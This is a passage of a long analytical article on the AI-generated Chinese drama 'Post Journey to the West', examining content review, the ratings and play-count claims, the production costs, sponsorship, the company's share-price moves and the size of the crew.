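The main argument for leaving these titles to platforms is volume. With about 1,770 new micro-dramas a day, a system built for a few hundred long series a year would soon have a backlog. A 20-day wait could also be longer than it takes to make a cheap AI drama, and the delay would hurt small producers most. Platforms can compare faces and footage automatically and take a title down within hours. In their February report on the industry, 张 and colleagues recommended making platforms more responsible for content while continuing to support producers.

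The new demand for human review of everything is realistic, despite the volume of releases. If a typical title lasts about an hour in total, like the one in the Wuhan copyright case, 300 people watching for six hours each could get through a day's releases. Several platforms would have to review the same title, and some titles would need a second viewing, but a few thousand reviewers would be a manageable expense in a market worth 100 billion yuan. The state could also do more of the reviewing itself if it chose to pay for it.

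The strongest reason to doubt the platforms' reviews is that platforms make money from the dramas they review. Yicai Global cites QuestMobile's estimate that Hongguo had 168 million daily users in July, more than Tencent Video, iQIYI, Youku and Mango TV combined. A company paid by advertisers earns more from a vulgar drama than a tasteful one if the vulgar one keeps more people watching. The NRTA had to tell platforms to stop paying people to watch, which suggests they may not prevent compulsive viewing on their own.

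Platforms can also be too strict. A platform gets into trouble for showing a harmful drama but not for turning down a good one, so its reviewers have reason to reject anything doubtful. The producer of a class-one drama is entitled to written reasons for a refusal, but the Measures give class-three producers no similar right. Class-three producers can try another platform, since the ban on going to a second reviewer covers only submissions to regulators. This protects them from one platform's arbitrary decision, but it also lets the producer of a bad drama look for the most careless reviewer.

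Having officials review more titles might improve taste, but it would also increase political control. The Measures prohibit obscenity and incitement to crime, but also "historical nihilism" and damage to the nation's honor.

The 68,000 removals suggest that checks before release missed a great deal, though most of those titles came out before the Measures took effect. The NRTA did not say which ones platforms had reviewed and which ones officials had approved, so it is unclear whether official reviewers do better than platforms.

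It seems reasonable to let platforms do the first review of the cheapest titles, provided that someone with no stake in the advertising regularly checks a random sample of what they approve. The December campaign provides some outside checking through a public complaints channel and observer groups of viewers, experts and journalists. Its penalties also suit large companies better. Under the Measures, a company that airs something other than the approved version of a class-one or class-two drama can be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which would hardly affect Hongguo. If its new episodes were suspended, Hongguo would lose viewers and advertising every day.

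## Measuring the audience and the reviews

Hunan TV aired the first five episodes of *Post Journey to the West* after reviewers cleared them. Within two days, the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 called the series a "ratings champion" in the headline of *無真人演員！中國首部AI長劇《後西遊記》開播* (2026). The next day, 快科技 wrote "first in the ratings" in a headline, but its article reported only that, on its first day, the series had the highest real-time rating among provincial satellite channels in its time slot.

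### Ratings and shares

A rating is a percentage of all the televisions in a measuring firm's sample, while a share is a percentage of only those that are on. If the sample has *N* televisions, and at a given moment *U* are on and *V* are tuned to Hunan TV, the channel's rating is *V*/*N* and its share is *V*/*U*. The share is nearly always much larger because most people aren't watching television at any given moment.

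A real-time rating is *V*/*N* at one moment, and the peak is its highest value. The average rating is the mean over the whole broadcast, so it better indicates how many people stayed. A programme can have a high peak because viewers tune in for a few minutes and leave.

The press quoted two firms, Huan.TV and Kuyun, which both collect data from internet-connected televisions. They count sets, so a television playing to an empty room counts as much as one watched by a family of four. They don't count people watching on phones, which matters because the series came out on Mango TV two hours before each evening's broadcast.

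### Several rankings for one evening

Most of the premiere's figures come from Yicai Global, which used Huan.TV's data, and from the Beijing News reporter 杨, who used Kuyun's. 北京日报's *AI长剧首次登陆卫视黄金档，为何盯上西游IP？* (2026) attributes the first-place ranking to Hunan TV itself. Kuyun's exact percentages appear in 新浪剧评社's *《后西游记》人物排行榜* (2026), a ranking of the drama's characters that reads as if a machine wrote it. These percentages are plausible but need more caution than the other figures.

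| Figure | What it measures | Data from | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | Average rating | Huan.TV | Yicai Global |
| 0.33% | Peak rating | Huan.TV | Yicai Global |
| Top three | Rank among that day's prime-time dramas on satellite channels | Huan.TV | Yicai Global |
| First | Real-time rank among provincial channels in the same slot | Kuyun | 杨 |
| First | Real-time rank among provincial channels in the same slot | Hunan TV | 北京日报 |
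| 0.3384% | Peak real-time rating | Kuyun | 新浪剧评社 |
| 1.7862% | Share | Kuyun | 新浪剧评社 |
| Over 1.5% | Share | "Media reports" | Chen |

Chen writes of "a peak real-time rating and a market share of over 1.5 percent". The 1.5% only makes sense as the share, and it fits Kuyun's share of 1.79%. Taking it as the rating too would make the rating more than four times the real figure. If Kuyun's rating and share describe the same moment, dividing the rating by the share gives *U*/*N*, or about 19%, so roughly one television in five was on then.

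"First" and "top three" can also both be true. "Top three" almost certainly means second or third, since a first place would be reported as first, but the two rankings covered different sets of dramas. Huan.TV ranked dramas across all of prime time, while Kuyun compared only provincial channels in one slot. A drama that aired an hour later, or on one of the national broadcaster's channels, could beat the Hunan series in Huan.TV's ranking and be absent from Kuyun's. The two rankings may also use different statistics. A rival that held steady at 0.30% all evening would beat the series' average of 0.27% but trail it in the minutes when it reached 0.33%.

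The first-place rankings reported by Kuyun and Hunan TV are probably the same result, because broadcasters usually get such rankings from audience-measurement firms. The two reports should not count as independent confirmation.

By the end of September the claim had become a little broader than the one made on 31 August. In the version that 钛媒体 took from the Hunan broadcaster, which omits the words "real-time", the channel's prime-time slot ranked first among provincial channels while the first batch aired. The slot may also have ranked first on average.

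An average rating of 0.27% means that about one television in 370 was tuned to the show. China's 2020 census counted about 494 million family households, so if the rating held for all of them, about 1.3 million households were watching at a typical moment. That is a respectable audience for a satellite channel now that so much viewing has moved online, but it is small compared with the billions cited in the publicity.

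### What Hunan TV's dramas usually get

第一财经's *芒果超媒前三季度营收超93亿，AIGC重构公司估值逻辑* (2026) lists five dramas from Mango TV's parent company that finished among Kuyun's top six on satellite television in the third quarter: *Post Journey to the West*, *野狗骨头*, *御廷谣*, *炽夏* and *飞到我心上*. The article is promotional in tone, but its list makes the AI series look less remarkable. If one group's dramas take five of the top six places, winning the slot is close to normal for Hunan TV, and much of the credit for the series' first place belongs to the channel.

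The next hit was *玉簟秋*, a drama set in Republican China. It came first nine times in a row in the autumn and peaked above 0.6%, nearly twice the AI series' opening-night peak. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a drama with a long run has many evenings on which to reach its peak, and audiences often grow as word spreads. Comparing premieres or averages would be better. But the AI series' opening night had an advantage that ordinary dramas lack, since many people must have tuned in just to see what the "first AI drama" looked like.

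Competition was also thin. 第一财经 cites figures from the data firm Yunhe showing that 61 fewer new Chinese long dramas came out in the third quarter than a year earlier, a fall of 49%. So *Post Journey to the West* was "top-rated" only for one slot and one class of channel. It performed like a normal Hunan TV drama rather than one of the biggest, which is still a good result for a series with no actors on screen.

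第一财经 goes further and writes that the results reached "S-level", a label Chinese platforms normally use for their top-budget productions. The article gives no audience threshold for the label, and a peak of about half that of *玉簟秋* does not obviously qualify.

### From 150 million plays to 470 million

Mango TV's own count of plays looks far more impressive than the ratings. A third measure used in the publicity, "total reach", counts how often material about the series appeared or was viewed online. 21世纪经济报道 took its reach figure from the research firm Meilande. The 9 September figure for plays comes from 经济观察报's *AI长剧登陆卫视黄金档，《后西游记》导演幕后揭秘* (2026).

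| Date in 2026 | Plays on Mango TV | Total reach | Appearances on trending lists | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | | 1.96 billion | 66 | 杨 |
| 5 September | 150 million | nearly 3 billion | 258 | 21世纪经济报道 |
| 9 September | over 200 million | | | 经济观察报 |
| 10 October | over 470 million | | | 紫牛新闻 |
| 27 October | | over 4 billion | over 300 | 第一财经 |

The 150 million plays exclude trailers and clips, and average 30 million for each of the five full episodes. The number of people could be well below that if the platform counts a new play whenever someone resumes an episode on another device. If viewers started each episode twice on average, 30 million plays would mean 15 million people, some of whom will have stopped watching after a minute.

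The average also doesn't show how plays fell from one episode to the next, which is the most useful information. If each of the five episodes had 30 million plays, almost everybody stayed. If they had 60, 35, 25, 18 and 12 million, the total would still be 150 million, but four fifths of the opening audience would have left by the end.

The online audience was probably several times larger than the television audience. The 30 million online plays and the average television audience of 1.3 million households aren't directly comparable, because plays accumulate over days while an average rating describes a typical minute. But even a cautious estimate based on the plays puts the online audience well above the television figure.

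For comparison, *传媒互联网行业长视频3Q26* (张 and 焦, 2026), the broker CICC's review of the third quarter of 2026, reports that the 20 most-watched long dramas drew 10.6 billion "effective plays", an average of 530 million each. The total was down 27% from a year earlier. Effective plays are Yunhe's measure, which tries to filter out very short views and suspicious clicks, so they are far lower than a platform's raw count. Another firm, Maoyan, counted 1.275 billion effective plays for *野狗骨头*, while 第一财经 reported more than 3.4 billion cumulative plays.

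If the same ratio held for *Post Journey to the West*, its 470 million plays by October would amount to about 176 million effective plays, a third of the top-20 average. The series compares much better per episode, with nearly 18 million effective plays against 13 to 18 million for a top-20 drama of 30 to 40 episodes. I would not rely much on this comparison, because the ratio comes from a single drama, the top-20 figure covers only one quarter, and early episodes usually draw more plays than late ones, which favors a ten-episode series.

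The measuring firms Maoyan and Yunhe disagree on the quarter's top show. Maoyan ranked *野狗骨头* first for effective plays, but it is not in Yunhe's top three, as 张 and 焦 report them.

### Reach without viewers

The reach figures are a poor measure of viewing. The first-day total of 1.96 billion is larger than China's population, so it must count people more than once. Every post, repost and news item about the series can add to the total, including attacks and posts by people who never watched it. 北京日报 noted that most social media discussion was about the first long AI drama airing on satellite television, rather than its plot or characters.

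(The first day's publicity also included 150 million exposures for the main topic on social media. It is easy to confuse these with the 150 million plays, which Mango TV reached five days later.)

The reach figures are more informative about when the series drew attention. Nearly half of the total reported in late October came on the first day. Appearances on trending lists fell even more steeply, with 258 by 5 September and only about 50 more over the next seven weeks, even though the second batch of episodes aired in that period. By October an AI drama was mostly no longer news, so the second batch is a better test of whether people liked the series.

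### Whether viewers came back in October

The second batch began on 4 October, during the National Day holiday, when people have more time to watch. Six days later, 紫牛新闻 reported that the series had "many times" ranked first in real time among provincial channels, by both Kuyun's and Huan.TV's data, but gave no percentages. After the first batch, 21世纪经济报道 had reported five consecutive first places on Kuyun, one for each evening if Hunan TV showed an episode a night. The vaguer "many times" may mean that the series missed first place on an evening or two, since publicists would probably have said so if it had ranked first every evening, but this is a guess from the wording.

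Plays rose by about 270 million between 9 September and 10 October. Some of these were plays of the old episodes, which latecomers were still watching and some fans will have rewatched before the new batch. The first batch had 150 million plays after its first five evenings. The second matched that at a similar age only if the old episodes took no more than about 120 million of the 270 million. The old episodes had gained 50 million in only four days in early September, so they might have exceeded that limit, but interest normally fades quickly once a batch has ended. A large part of the audience probably returned, but it is impossible to tell from a combined total whether it was as large as the first time.

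There is little sign so far that the series changed Mango TV's audience as a whole. *芒果超媒(300413)三季报点评* (杨, 杨 and 马, 2026) estimates that the membership business improved in the third quarter, but links this to a fading problem with distribution partners. The series was available for only the last month of that quarter. Mango TV released 13 new long dramas in the same three months, twice as many as a year earlier, so even a clear rise in viewers could have been due to other dramas.

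### Good heavens, stiff faces

Viewers disagreed sharply about the first batch. China Newsweek found that some praised the "Eastern mythological" texture of the pictures, while others complained of stiff faces and a plot that hardly moved. Chen reports praise for the invented world and refined images, but doubts about the characters' depth. 北京日报 reported complaints that the story dragged and the emotions were thin, and 三立新聞網 mentions stiff movement, part of what Chinese viewers call "AI flavour".

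Zhang Peng, a cultural researcher at Nanjing Normal University, made both points to Chen. Zhang thought the series showed how well AI can render grand mythological scenes, but said that "the micro-expressions are stiff, emotional progression is formulaic", and that the characters lacked the tension of live actors. Zhang's deeper objection was that adapting a classic requires responding to human dilemmas from lived experience. In Zhang's view, AI can build the visual skeleton of a sequel but cannot understand the faith, sacrifice and compassion behind the original.

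The complaint about faces is a fair criticism of the AI, because the models produced the faces and the crew itself struggled with them. The argument about lived experience is less convincing as an explanation of this drama's faults, since human screenwriters designed the story and its emotional development, so any formulaic emotion in the script is their work. Li Dongshen stresses the human script whenever critics say the series has no soul, but that also means he takes responsibility for the slow plot.

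The entertainment analyst 张书乐 gave 北京日报 two reasons why the material should suit AI. Mythological characters wear a kind of mask, he said, so viewers are less likely to notice the stiffness of generated human faces. The journey from place to place also makes each episode fairly self-contained, which helps because the models are weak at long continuous stories. The first reason held only in part, since many viewers noticed the faces anyway. The second can't be tested until the pilgrimage starts.

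Reactions to the second batch are harder to judge because 紫牛新闻 quotes only enthusiasts. They liked the fights best: a battle in a graveyard of writing brushes, an ink pool that turns into a black dragon, and the god Nezha charging into the ranks with three heads and six weapons. "This is what I watch *Journey to the West* for," one viewer wrote. The reporter also enjoyed the jokes about office life, in which weary gods grumble at the heavenly banquet like staff in a company tea room. These reactions suggest that the second batch is faster and livelier than the first, but they don't show that the acting improved. Viewers who disliked the faces in September may have stopped watching by October, and so left no comments.

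The commentator Hu Xijin had a different objection. According to 快科技, he "strongly" hoped that the technology would not move on to realistic series and cinema films, which need real actors. This objection does not extend to fantasy such as Post Journey to the West.

### Li's answers to the critics

Li, who had accepted the complaint about the slow pace, told Yang that the pace came from his years in documentaries, where he was used to explaining every step of a complicated argument. But he said some viewers who commented had not found it slow. He also wondered whether anyone could sit through a long drama cut at the speed of a micro-drama. His doubt is sensible, and recutting a single 40-minute episode at two speeds could settle it fairly cheaply.

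He is willing to change because he thinks of the series as a "visual product" meant to give people pleasure, whereas he thought of his documentaries as creative works. He used to hold firmly to his own taste, but now he wants to know what viewers like. He told China Newsweek that the pain of making the documentaries was that nobody watched them, so he already saw controversy as a victory, though a bad series could also cause controversy.

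Before the premiere, Li expected 70% of reviews to be good and 30% bad. He described three kinds of critic to 杨: people who dislike anything made with AI, people who object to the pace, and people who object to yet another use of *Journey to the West*. In China Newsweek, he said the second group objected to the acting and the pictures instead. Acting is a more serious complaint than pace because it is harder to fix by recutting.

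Li also predicted that the balance would improve to 80% against 20% once people had seen all five episodes. It might well do so even if no viewer changes their mind. If 70 of 100 viewers like the series and all of them finish it, but half of the other 30 stop watching, the fans make up 82% of those who finish. A rising share of good reviews is therefore weak evidence that a series wins people over, unless somebody also counts the viewers who stopped watching.

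These percentages were forecasts. Li said he planned to collect and analyze comments from across the internet because individual reactions were too personal to judge by. He gave the series 8.5 out of 10, and says over half of his documentaries have received 9.0 or more. An audience score from Douban, where Chinese viewers rate films and dramas, would be more independent than the director's, but people who reject AI on principle can also vote there.

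How much that group matters depends on how the AI label affects viewers. Ren Xu expects people to stop caring whether a drama is AI-made or live action, as long as it is good enough. Consistent with this, 北京日报's reporter observed that viewers did not lower their standards for plot and acting just because AI had made the series. Li's first category implies that the label does matter to at least some people, who make up their minds because of it before watching. Comments on *Post Journey to the West* cannot show whether viewers were reacting to the label or to the series itself, because nearly everyone knew how Mango TV had made it, and a viewer who expects stiff faces will look for them. Telling the two apart requires an experiment in which two randomly chosen groups watch the same scene and only one learns that it is AI-generated. A difference between their scores would measure prejudice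 for or against AI, while faults that both groups noticed would be faults in the scene.

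## What the series cost and what it earned

*Post Journey to the West* did about as well on television as Hunan TV's dramas usually do, so whether it was a financial success depends largely on how little it cost.

### 27 million yuan for thirty episodes

Li Dongshen usually gives the cost as 900,000 yuan (about $134,000) an episode, or 22,500 yuan a minute. Tencent Technology puts the whole season at about 27 million yuan ($4 million). Li told its interviewers that computing accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the cost and people for most of the rest.

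| Yuan | Per finished minute | Per episode | 30 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,500–5,600 | 180,000–225,000 | 5.4–6.75 million |
| Labor and everything else | 16,900–18,000 | 675,000–720,000 | 20.25–21.6 million |
| Total | 22,500 | 900,000 | 27 million |

The labor figure is plausible for the whole season. If about a hundred people work for the planned eight to nine months, it comes to 22,500 to 27,000 yuan per person per month. China Newsweek gives 18,000 to 50,000 yuan as the usual monthly pay for AI jobs in film and television. The labor budget is therefore a little tight, especially since it also has to cover the voice actors' fees.

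The average of 900,000 yuan per episode is a forecast for the whole season, which still has 20 episodes to air. It can't be the actual cost of each of the first five episodes. Those took four months, and at that average their share of the labor budget would have paid each crew member less than 9,000 yuan a month. The average is plausible only if some of the crew's time in those months also counts toward the later episodes it was already making. The forecast will be too low if the crew keeps remaking half its work.

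Some costs may not be in the budget. Li told 杨 that technical teams from Seedance and Mango Excellent Media had worked alongside the crew throughout, and Ren Xu told 钛媒体 that Mango TV's partnership with ByteDance's cloud business included early trials. It is unclear who paid for the engineers, or whether Mango TV got a discount. The budget probably also excludes the years of work on Lumecreate. A studio without these advantages should expect to pay more than 900,000 yuan for the same episode.

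### Checking the computing bill

If a finished minute needs *r* minutes of generated footage, made in clips of *L* seconds that cost *p* yuan each, generating its video costs 60*rp*/*L* yuan. For a major fight, where *r* is about 60 and the clips last 30 seconds, that is about 120*p* yuan per finished minute.

According to 刘, one generation now costs from ten-odd to several tens of yuan. If that means 10 to 50 yuan, a finished minute costs 1,200 to 6,000 yuan. This assumes that every clip is 30 seconds long, that Mango TV paid those prices, and that video generation was the only computing cost. 刘 reports that a 4K clip can cost more than 100 yuan. At that price, one minute of a fight would use over half the total budget for an average minute, so the crew can't have generated many fights in 4K.

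Li's computing share, 4,500 to 5,600 yuan a minute, is near the top of the estimated range, which is high for an average that includes quiet conversations. It looks even higher compared with market prices. IT时报's *一部AI剧带飞芒果超媒，两天涨40%，《后西游记》凭什么？* (2026) describes a price war that had brought 2K video down to 0.8 yuan a second. At that rate, even the 60 minutes of footage for a minute of fighting would cost only 2,880 yuan. Someone in the trade told 电厂, for *芒果超媒涨停背后* (2026), that computing for a high-quality AI drama had cost 1,500 to 2,000 yuan a minute at the start of the year and much less since.

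The most likely explanation is that Li's share also covers still pictures, lip-syncing, upscaling and discarded versions of episodes. The crew may also have paid higher prices in the spring. Li's estimate is the right order of magnitude, but it is high enough to include much work that never reached the screen.

### A fight that cost less than a conversation

Li often illustrates the savings with Tongbi's three-minute revenge fight in the third episode. He told 杨 that it cost 20,000 to 30,000 yuan and would have cost 4 to 5 million by any earlier method. He told 刘 that it cost 30,000 to 40,000 yuan, compared with about 4 million. By his figures, the fight was 100 to 250 times cheaper, a far bigger saving than anyone claims for the whole series.

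Three minutes of the series cost 67,500 yuan on average, so the fight would have cost 30% to 60% of that, even though fights need the most footage. Tencent Technology pointed out this discrepancy to Li and asked which figure was the real cost. Li replied that he had given different reference figures on different occasions, then repeated the figures.

They could be compatible if the figure for the fight covers only the extra cost of that scene. Generating the video would cost 3,600 to 18,000 yuan by the estimate above, leaving some money for the people who ran the model. The costs of the character designs, script, voices and editing would then be included in the average but not in the figure for the fight. If so, Li is comparing part of the AI cost with the full cost of a conventional shoot, including the sets. The savings on the fight are surely large, but "100 times cheaper" is not reliable.

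### A tenth of what?

Since the premiere, "a tenth of the cost" has been used to compare the series with different tiers of drama. Cai Huaijun, the chairman of Mango Excellent Media, first said that the series had cost "a fraction" of a comparable S-level live-action drama, as 第一财经 reported on 2 September in *芒果超媒董事长蔡怀军：AI长剧《后西游记》成本仅为同类S级真人剧几分之一*. Nine days later he repeated this to 21世纪经济报道 and added that the series had cost an eighth to a tenth as much as a leading costume drama at S+, the tier above S. By November, Zhang and Bai had reported Ren as giving the same range, but for S-level drama. Meanwhile, 第一财经 had put the cost at about 20% of that of an S-level drama of the same length.

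The table shows what each comparison implies for a 30-episode season if the AI series costs 27 million yuan. The last three ratios follow from the per-minute prices Li gave in interviews.

| Compared with | Cost of the AI series | Implied cost of the alternative | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-level live action | About a fifth | 135 million yuan | 第一财经 |
| S-level live action | An eighth to a tenth | 216–270 million yuan | Ren Xu |
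| S+ costume drama | An eighth to a tenth | 216–270 million yuan | Cai Huaijun |
| Animated series | About a thirteenth | 360 million yuan | Li Dongshen |
| Television drama | About a thirtieth | 840 million yuan | Li Dongshen |
| Animated film | About a forty-fourth | 1.2 billion yuan | Li Dongshen |

Li's figure for television, 700,000 yuan a minute, is the least credible. At that rate, one episode would cost 28 million yuan, more than the whole AI season. In the same answer to China Newsweek, Li seems to say that the season's budget would pay for only two or three episodes of a top drama. That would put a top episode at 9 to 13.5 million yuan and the AI series at a tenth to a fifteenth of the cost, much closer to what Cai and Ren say.

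"A tenth" is a reasonable estimate against the most expensive costume dramas and against animation. For an ordinary S-level drama, a fifth is safer, since Cai himself claimed the larger saving only for the more expensive tier. The company was more careful with investors, telling them on the day of the premiere only that savings depend on the type of project, the production standard and how much of the work uses AI, according to 王 (2026), in *《后西游记》开播、芒果TV涨停，AI长剧能否让视频平台利润回升？*.

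All these comparisons assume that Mango TV would otherwise have filmed the same battles in heaven with sets and actors, but it would more likely have made something cheaper or nothing at all. Li told Yang that live action was hard to compare because the production standards differ. A conventional budget also pays for actors whom viewers and advertisers already know, so a drama that costs a tenth as much may bring in less.

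The series was expensive for an AI production. Brokers cited by China Newsweek put AI drama in a live-action style at 1,000 to 2,500 yuan a minute, so *Post Journey to the West* cost between nine and 22 times as much. They also said AI had cut costs by 80% to 90%, which implies that such drama cost 5,000 to 25,000 yuan a minute before AI. By those figures, the series cost about as much per minute as the more expensive conventional productions. At the bottom of the market, an amateur named 小林 told IT时报 that she had made 50 short episodes in two months for 15,000 to 20,000 yuan. That is 120 to 160 yuan a minute, presumably without paying herself.

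### Subscriptions, a sponsor and plush monkeys

According to Li, subscriptions brought in more than 800,000 yuan on the first day. He told China Newsweek that, with an episode costing 900,000 yuan, the investment was certain to be recovered. But the first batch had five episodes, which cost 4.5 million yuan at that rate. At 800,000 yuan a day, it would take more than 11 days to recover the cost of the ten episodes released by October and 34 days to recover the cost of the season, and few series sustain their opening-day revenue for that long.

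It is also unclear how anyone linked the subscriptions to this series, because a membership gives access to everything on Mango TV. The platform might count people who paid from the series' own page, people who watched the series first after paying, or everyone who joined that evening. Each method gives a different total, and the last would include people who joined for another show. None of them would count existing members who stayed because of the series.

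The series' 800,000 yuan is believable for a heavily publicized premiere. Membership income in the first half of 2026 was 1.93 billion yuan, according to 杨 and colleagues, or about 10.7 million yuan a day, so the series would account for 7% or 8% of an average day's income. Some of the new members may have been shareholders. In *AI长剧《后西游记》上线，先冲进来的是A股股民*, 杨 and 陈 (2026) found "A-share investors reporting in" among the comments viewers posted over the opening scene.

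The series had no title sponsor when it began, but had one by the second episode. 第一财经 identifies the sponsor as Xiuzheng Pharmaceutical and also mentions mid-episode advertisements for a children's medicinal patch. Ren told 钛媒体 that an exclusive sponsor for a single drama was probably the first in the state broadcasting system in eight years. The price has not been made public. The series did not stand out among Mango TV's dramas for its number of advertisers. *玉簟秋* attracted more than ten brands, and *御廷谣* had eight brands and 47 advertising slots.

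Rolling review makes it harder to sell advertising early. 镜象娱乐 points out in *跟《牛来》坐一桌的《后西游记》，如何撬动百亿市值？* (2026) that television advertisers want certainty in advance, while this method keeps the story open. At least one company, the late sponsor, was willing to buy after seeing the reaction. Ren sees an advantage in the open script, because the pilgrims will soon travel to other mountains and the makers can work with tourist destinations along the way. Such a deal could bring in money before an episode is made, but it would also give a sponsor some say in the pilgrims' route.

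The first merchandise was plush versions of Sun Xiaosheng and the fat little monkey, sold on Xiaomang, the Hunan broadcaster's shopping platform. Li also plans collectibles and everyday goods, but there are no sales figures yet. The series may also have brought in people Mango TV usually misses. Liu reports that about 70% of Mango TV's users were women, and that many of the newcomers were young and middle-aged men. How much these newcomers earn the platform depends on whether they stay for other programs or cancel after a month.

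### What is missing for a profit figure

Li says the platform will certainly make a profit. Ren is more cautious, and told Liu that Mango TV had treated the series as a strategic project from the start and had not calculated its short-term return in the usual way.

A full calculation of the series' profit would count revenue from the subscriptions it brought in, the sponsor's fee, other advertising, the profit on merchandise and the value of the Hunan TV broadcast. That value is hard to set because the channel and the platform belong to the same group, and because the series takes evening slots in which another drama could have earned money. The costs would include the 27 million yuan production budget, promotion and a share of the cost of Lumecreate. Only the production budget is known, and that figure comes from what the makers told journalists.

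Mango Excellent Media said in its third-quarter report that the project has "run through" its commercial chain, but the company has not disclosed separate revenue, profit or production costs for its AI business, according to 华尔街见闻's *芒果超媒前三季度净利下滑近八成，AIGC新故事尚待兑现* (2026). The series seems able to attract subscribers and a sponsor, but there is no evidence yet that it has earned back its cost.

Even a profitable series would barely affect Mango Excellent Media's results. The season's 27 million yuan is about 0.3% of the 9.35 billion yuan in revenue that the company reported for the first nine months of 2026. 杨 and colleagues also expect the series to have only a limited effect.

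### Investors buy before the premiere

On 31 August the shares rose by 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day, within about 16 minutes of the start of trading. The first episode came out hours later, so this first jump was not a response to ratings, reviews or subscriptions.

| Date in 2026 | Closing price, yuan | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 14.15 | Last trading day before the premiere |
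| 31 August | 16.98 | Premiere in the evening |
| 1 September | 20.38 | Second 20% rise |
| 2 September | 20.52 | The rise slows |
| 7 September | 22.10 | First trading day after the first batch |
| 11 September | 17.77 | Most of the gain since the premiere has gone |
| 27 October | 23.48 | Third-quarter results |

The company's market value rose by 11.65 billion yuan in the first two days, more than 430 times the season's budget. It fell by about 8.1 billion yuan between 7 and 11 September. The shares rose by almost 20% again on 9 October, when trading resumed after the holiday during which the second batch aired, and by late October they were above their September peak.

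The company's notice about the unusual trading in its shares said that its business had not materially changed and mentioned neither AI nor *Post Journey to the West*, as 文 (2026) reports in *两天两个“20CM”涨停，芒果超媒异动公告未提《后西游记》、AIGC*. Two other film companies whose shares had also jumped, Huanrui Century and Bona Film, told investors that only a small part of their income came from AI.

The company's results did not explain the price. Profit had fallen by 74% in the first half of the year, to 202 million yuan. In the third quarter it was 11.55 million yuan, 95% less than a year earlier and less than half the budget of the AI series. Over the nine months, the company lost 21 million yuan before tax, and a tax credit turned that into a profit. 第一财经 described the third quarter as a possible turning point because profit was almost five times that of the second, but the second quarter had been so weak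 that the increase means little. The series had only one month in the period, so it can't be blamed for the fall in profit or given much credit for the third-quarter increase.

A more sensible reason for buying the shares is that AI might lower the cost of everything Mango TV makes. The broker Zhongtai Securities estimated that the company could save 1.22 billion yuan if AI productions made up a quarter of its content. The broker may have based this on the 5.52 billion yuan of film and television rights the company added in 2025. A quarter of that is 1.38 billion yuan, and cutting it by just under 90% saves about 1.22 billion. If the broker did calculate it this way, the estimate depends on the optimistic claim that AI cuts costs to about a tenth. If AI cuts them only to a fifth, the saving falls to 1.1 billion yuan.

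The rise of 11.65 billion yuan in two days equals nine or ten years of the larger saving. That could be justified if the savings last, but it assumes that a quarter of the company's programs can switch to AI without losing viewers or advertisers. The ratings and the first day's subscriptions don't support so large an assumption. On 1 September, when the shares hit the daily limit for the second time, the series had less than 1% of online viewing and ranked 17th, according to Yunhe data reported by 杨 and 陈.

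Investors had not always welcomed news about AI production. When iQIYI launched its own AI production platform in April, its shares fell from $1.40 to $1.17 within the week. Mango TV had a finished series, a national channel to broadcast it on and perhaps better timing.

### Whether it works a second time

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, billed as China's first AI-generated cinema film, faced a much harder test because people had to buy a ticket. Bona Film released it on 23 October, and by 9 November it had taken 1.79 million yuan ($266,000), less than the cost of two episodes of *Post Journey to the West*. Even at the series' cost per minute, a 90-minute film would cost about 2 million yuan, and cinemas keep part of the takings.

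The film's failure shows that being first is not enough to sell tickets, and that low costs cannot make up for so few viewers. This one case doesn't show that audiences reject AI films, since most people may not have heard of it. Online, iQIYI's two *Soul Ferry* films had done better, passing 3 million yuan in shared revenue within three days, as 上海证券报 reported in *首部AIGC上星长剧《后西游记》火了* (2026). They had familiar characters and the backing of a large platform, much like the Hunan series.

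Mango TV's next AI series is a closer comparison. *Eternity: The Life of Xin Zhui* is set in the Western Han dynasty, about two thousand years ago. Mango TV announced it on 30 September for its own platform and Hunan TV, and 第一财经 listed it among the released titles by late October but gave no ratings or income. It has the same distribution as *Post Journey to the West*, but it doesn't have the Monkey King or the label of "first". If it also attracted subscribers and a sponsor, that would be better evidence that the business is viable than another rise in the share price.

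Mango TV has 28 AI works on its list, including two long dramas meant to match S-level live action. That shows it can commission more, but each new title will get less free publicity than the first. Liang Zikang, who runs the technology company 创壹科技, doubts that many others can do the same. He told China Newsweek that the series relied on a famous story, a satellite channel, a platform with its own computing power, and experience with official review, which smaller studios can't easily copy.

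Studios that do copy it may not keep the savings. IT时报 cites trade reports that about 90% of AI short-drama companies lose money, even though their productions cost far less per minute than Mango TV's. Wang Weiren, a producer who gave up short dramas in 2026, told China Newsweek that Hongguo had largely stopped guaranteeing minimum payments and that contractors' fees had fallen sharply as more people learned the tools. Low production costs attract competitors, who bid down prices. Mango TV is better placed than a contractor because it also buys programs and sells subscriptions, so it can gain when other companies' AI dramas get cheaper, although its rivals can buy those dramas too.

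## Which jobs the method removes and creates

Most of the cost of *Post Journey to the West* is for people, none of whom appears on screen. Li Dongshen says about a hundred people did the work of 2,000. Elsewhere in the industry, actors and crews say AI has taken their jobs.

### A crew of about a hundred

Outsiders imagine an AI drama crew as three to five people "drawing cards", so Tencent Technology asked Li what a crew of a hundred was doing. His answer differs from the breakdown Liu published two days later.

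| Task | Li, in Tencent Technology | 刘 |
|---|---|---|
| Directing and writing | Combined, with Li doing both | Number of writers not given |
| Art and design | Over 30 | About 15 |
| Generation | Over 50 | Seven teams of three or four, each with an AI director |
| Production management | Two | Not given |
| Editing | Not given | Not given |
| Whole crew | Over 100 | Nearly 100, of whom about 70 do core AI work |

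Seven teams of three or four make 21 to 28 people, or up to 35 if the directors are counted separately, which is still well short of Li's 50. Both interviews were in early September, so the crew can't have grown much between them. By Liu's numbers, at least 20 of the 70 core workers are in neither the art group nor the seven teams, and Li may have counted them in one or the other. Neither total seems to include the voice actors or the engineers from Mango TV and ByteDance.

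Two people could manage production because the crew used online management software and had no locations to book or cast to move around. The generation teams do more than the nickname "card drawer" suggests. According to Huang Dou, they plan the shots, write the instructions and choose among the clips, which takes some understanding of camerawork, emotion and plot.

Li told China Newsweek that 70% of the crew had no film background and that most of them came from fine art. 刘 reports that most core members of the generation teams came from schools such as the Beijing Film Academy, the Communication University of China and the Guangzhou Academy of Fine Arts. Both accounts can be true, because film schools also teach art and animation. Li also said that people who had studied directing were the least receptive to AI, since their main skill, controlling a set, was now "completely useless". But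 planning shots and judging performances are also a large part of a director's training, and Huang's teams do both all day.

### What disappeared and what appeared

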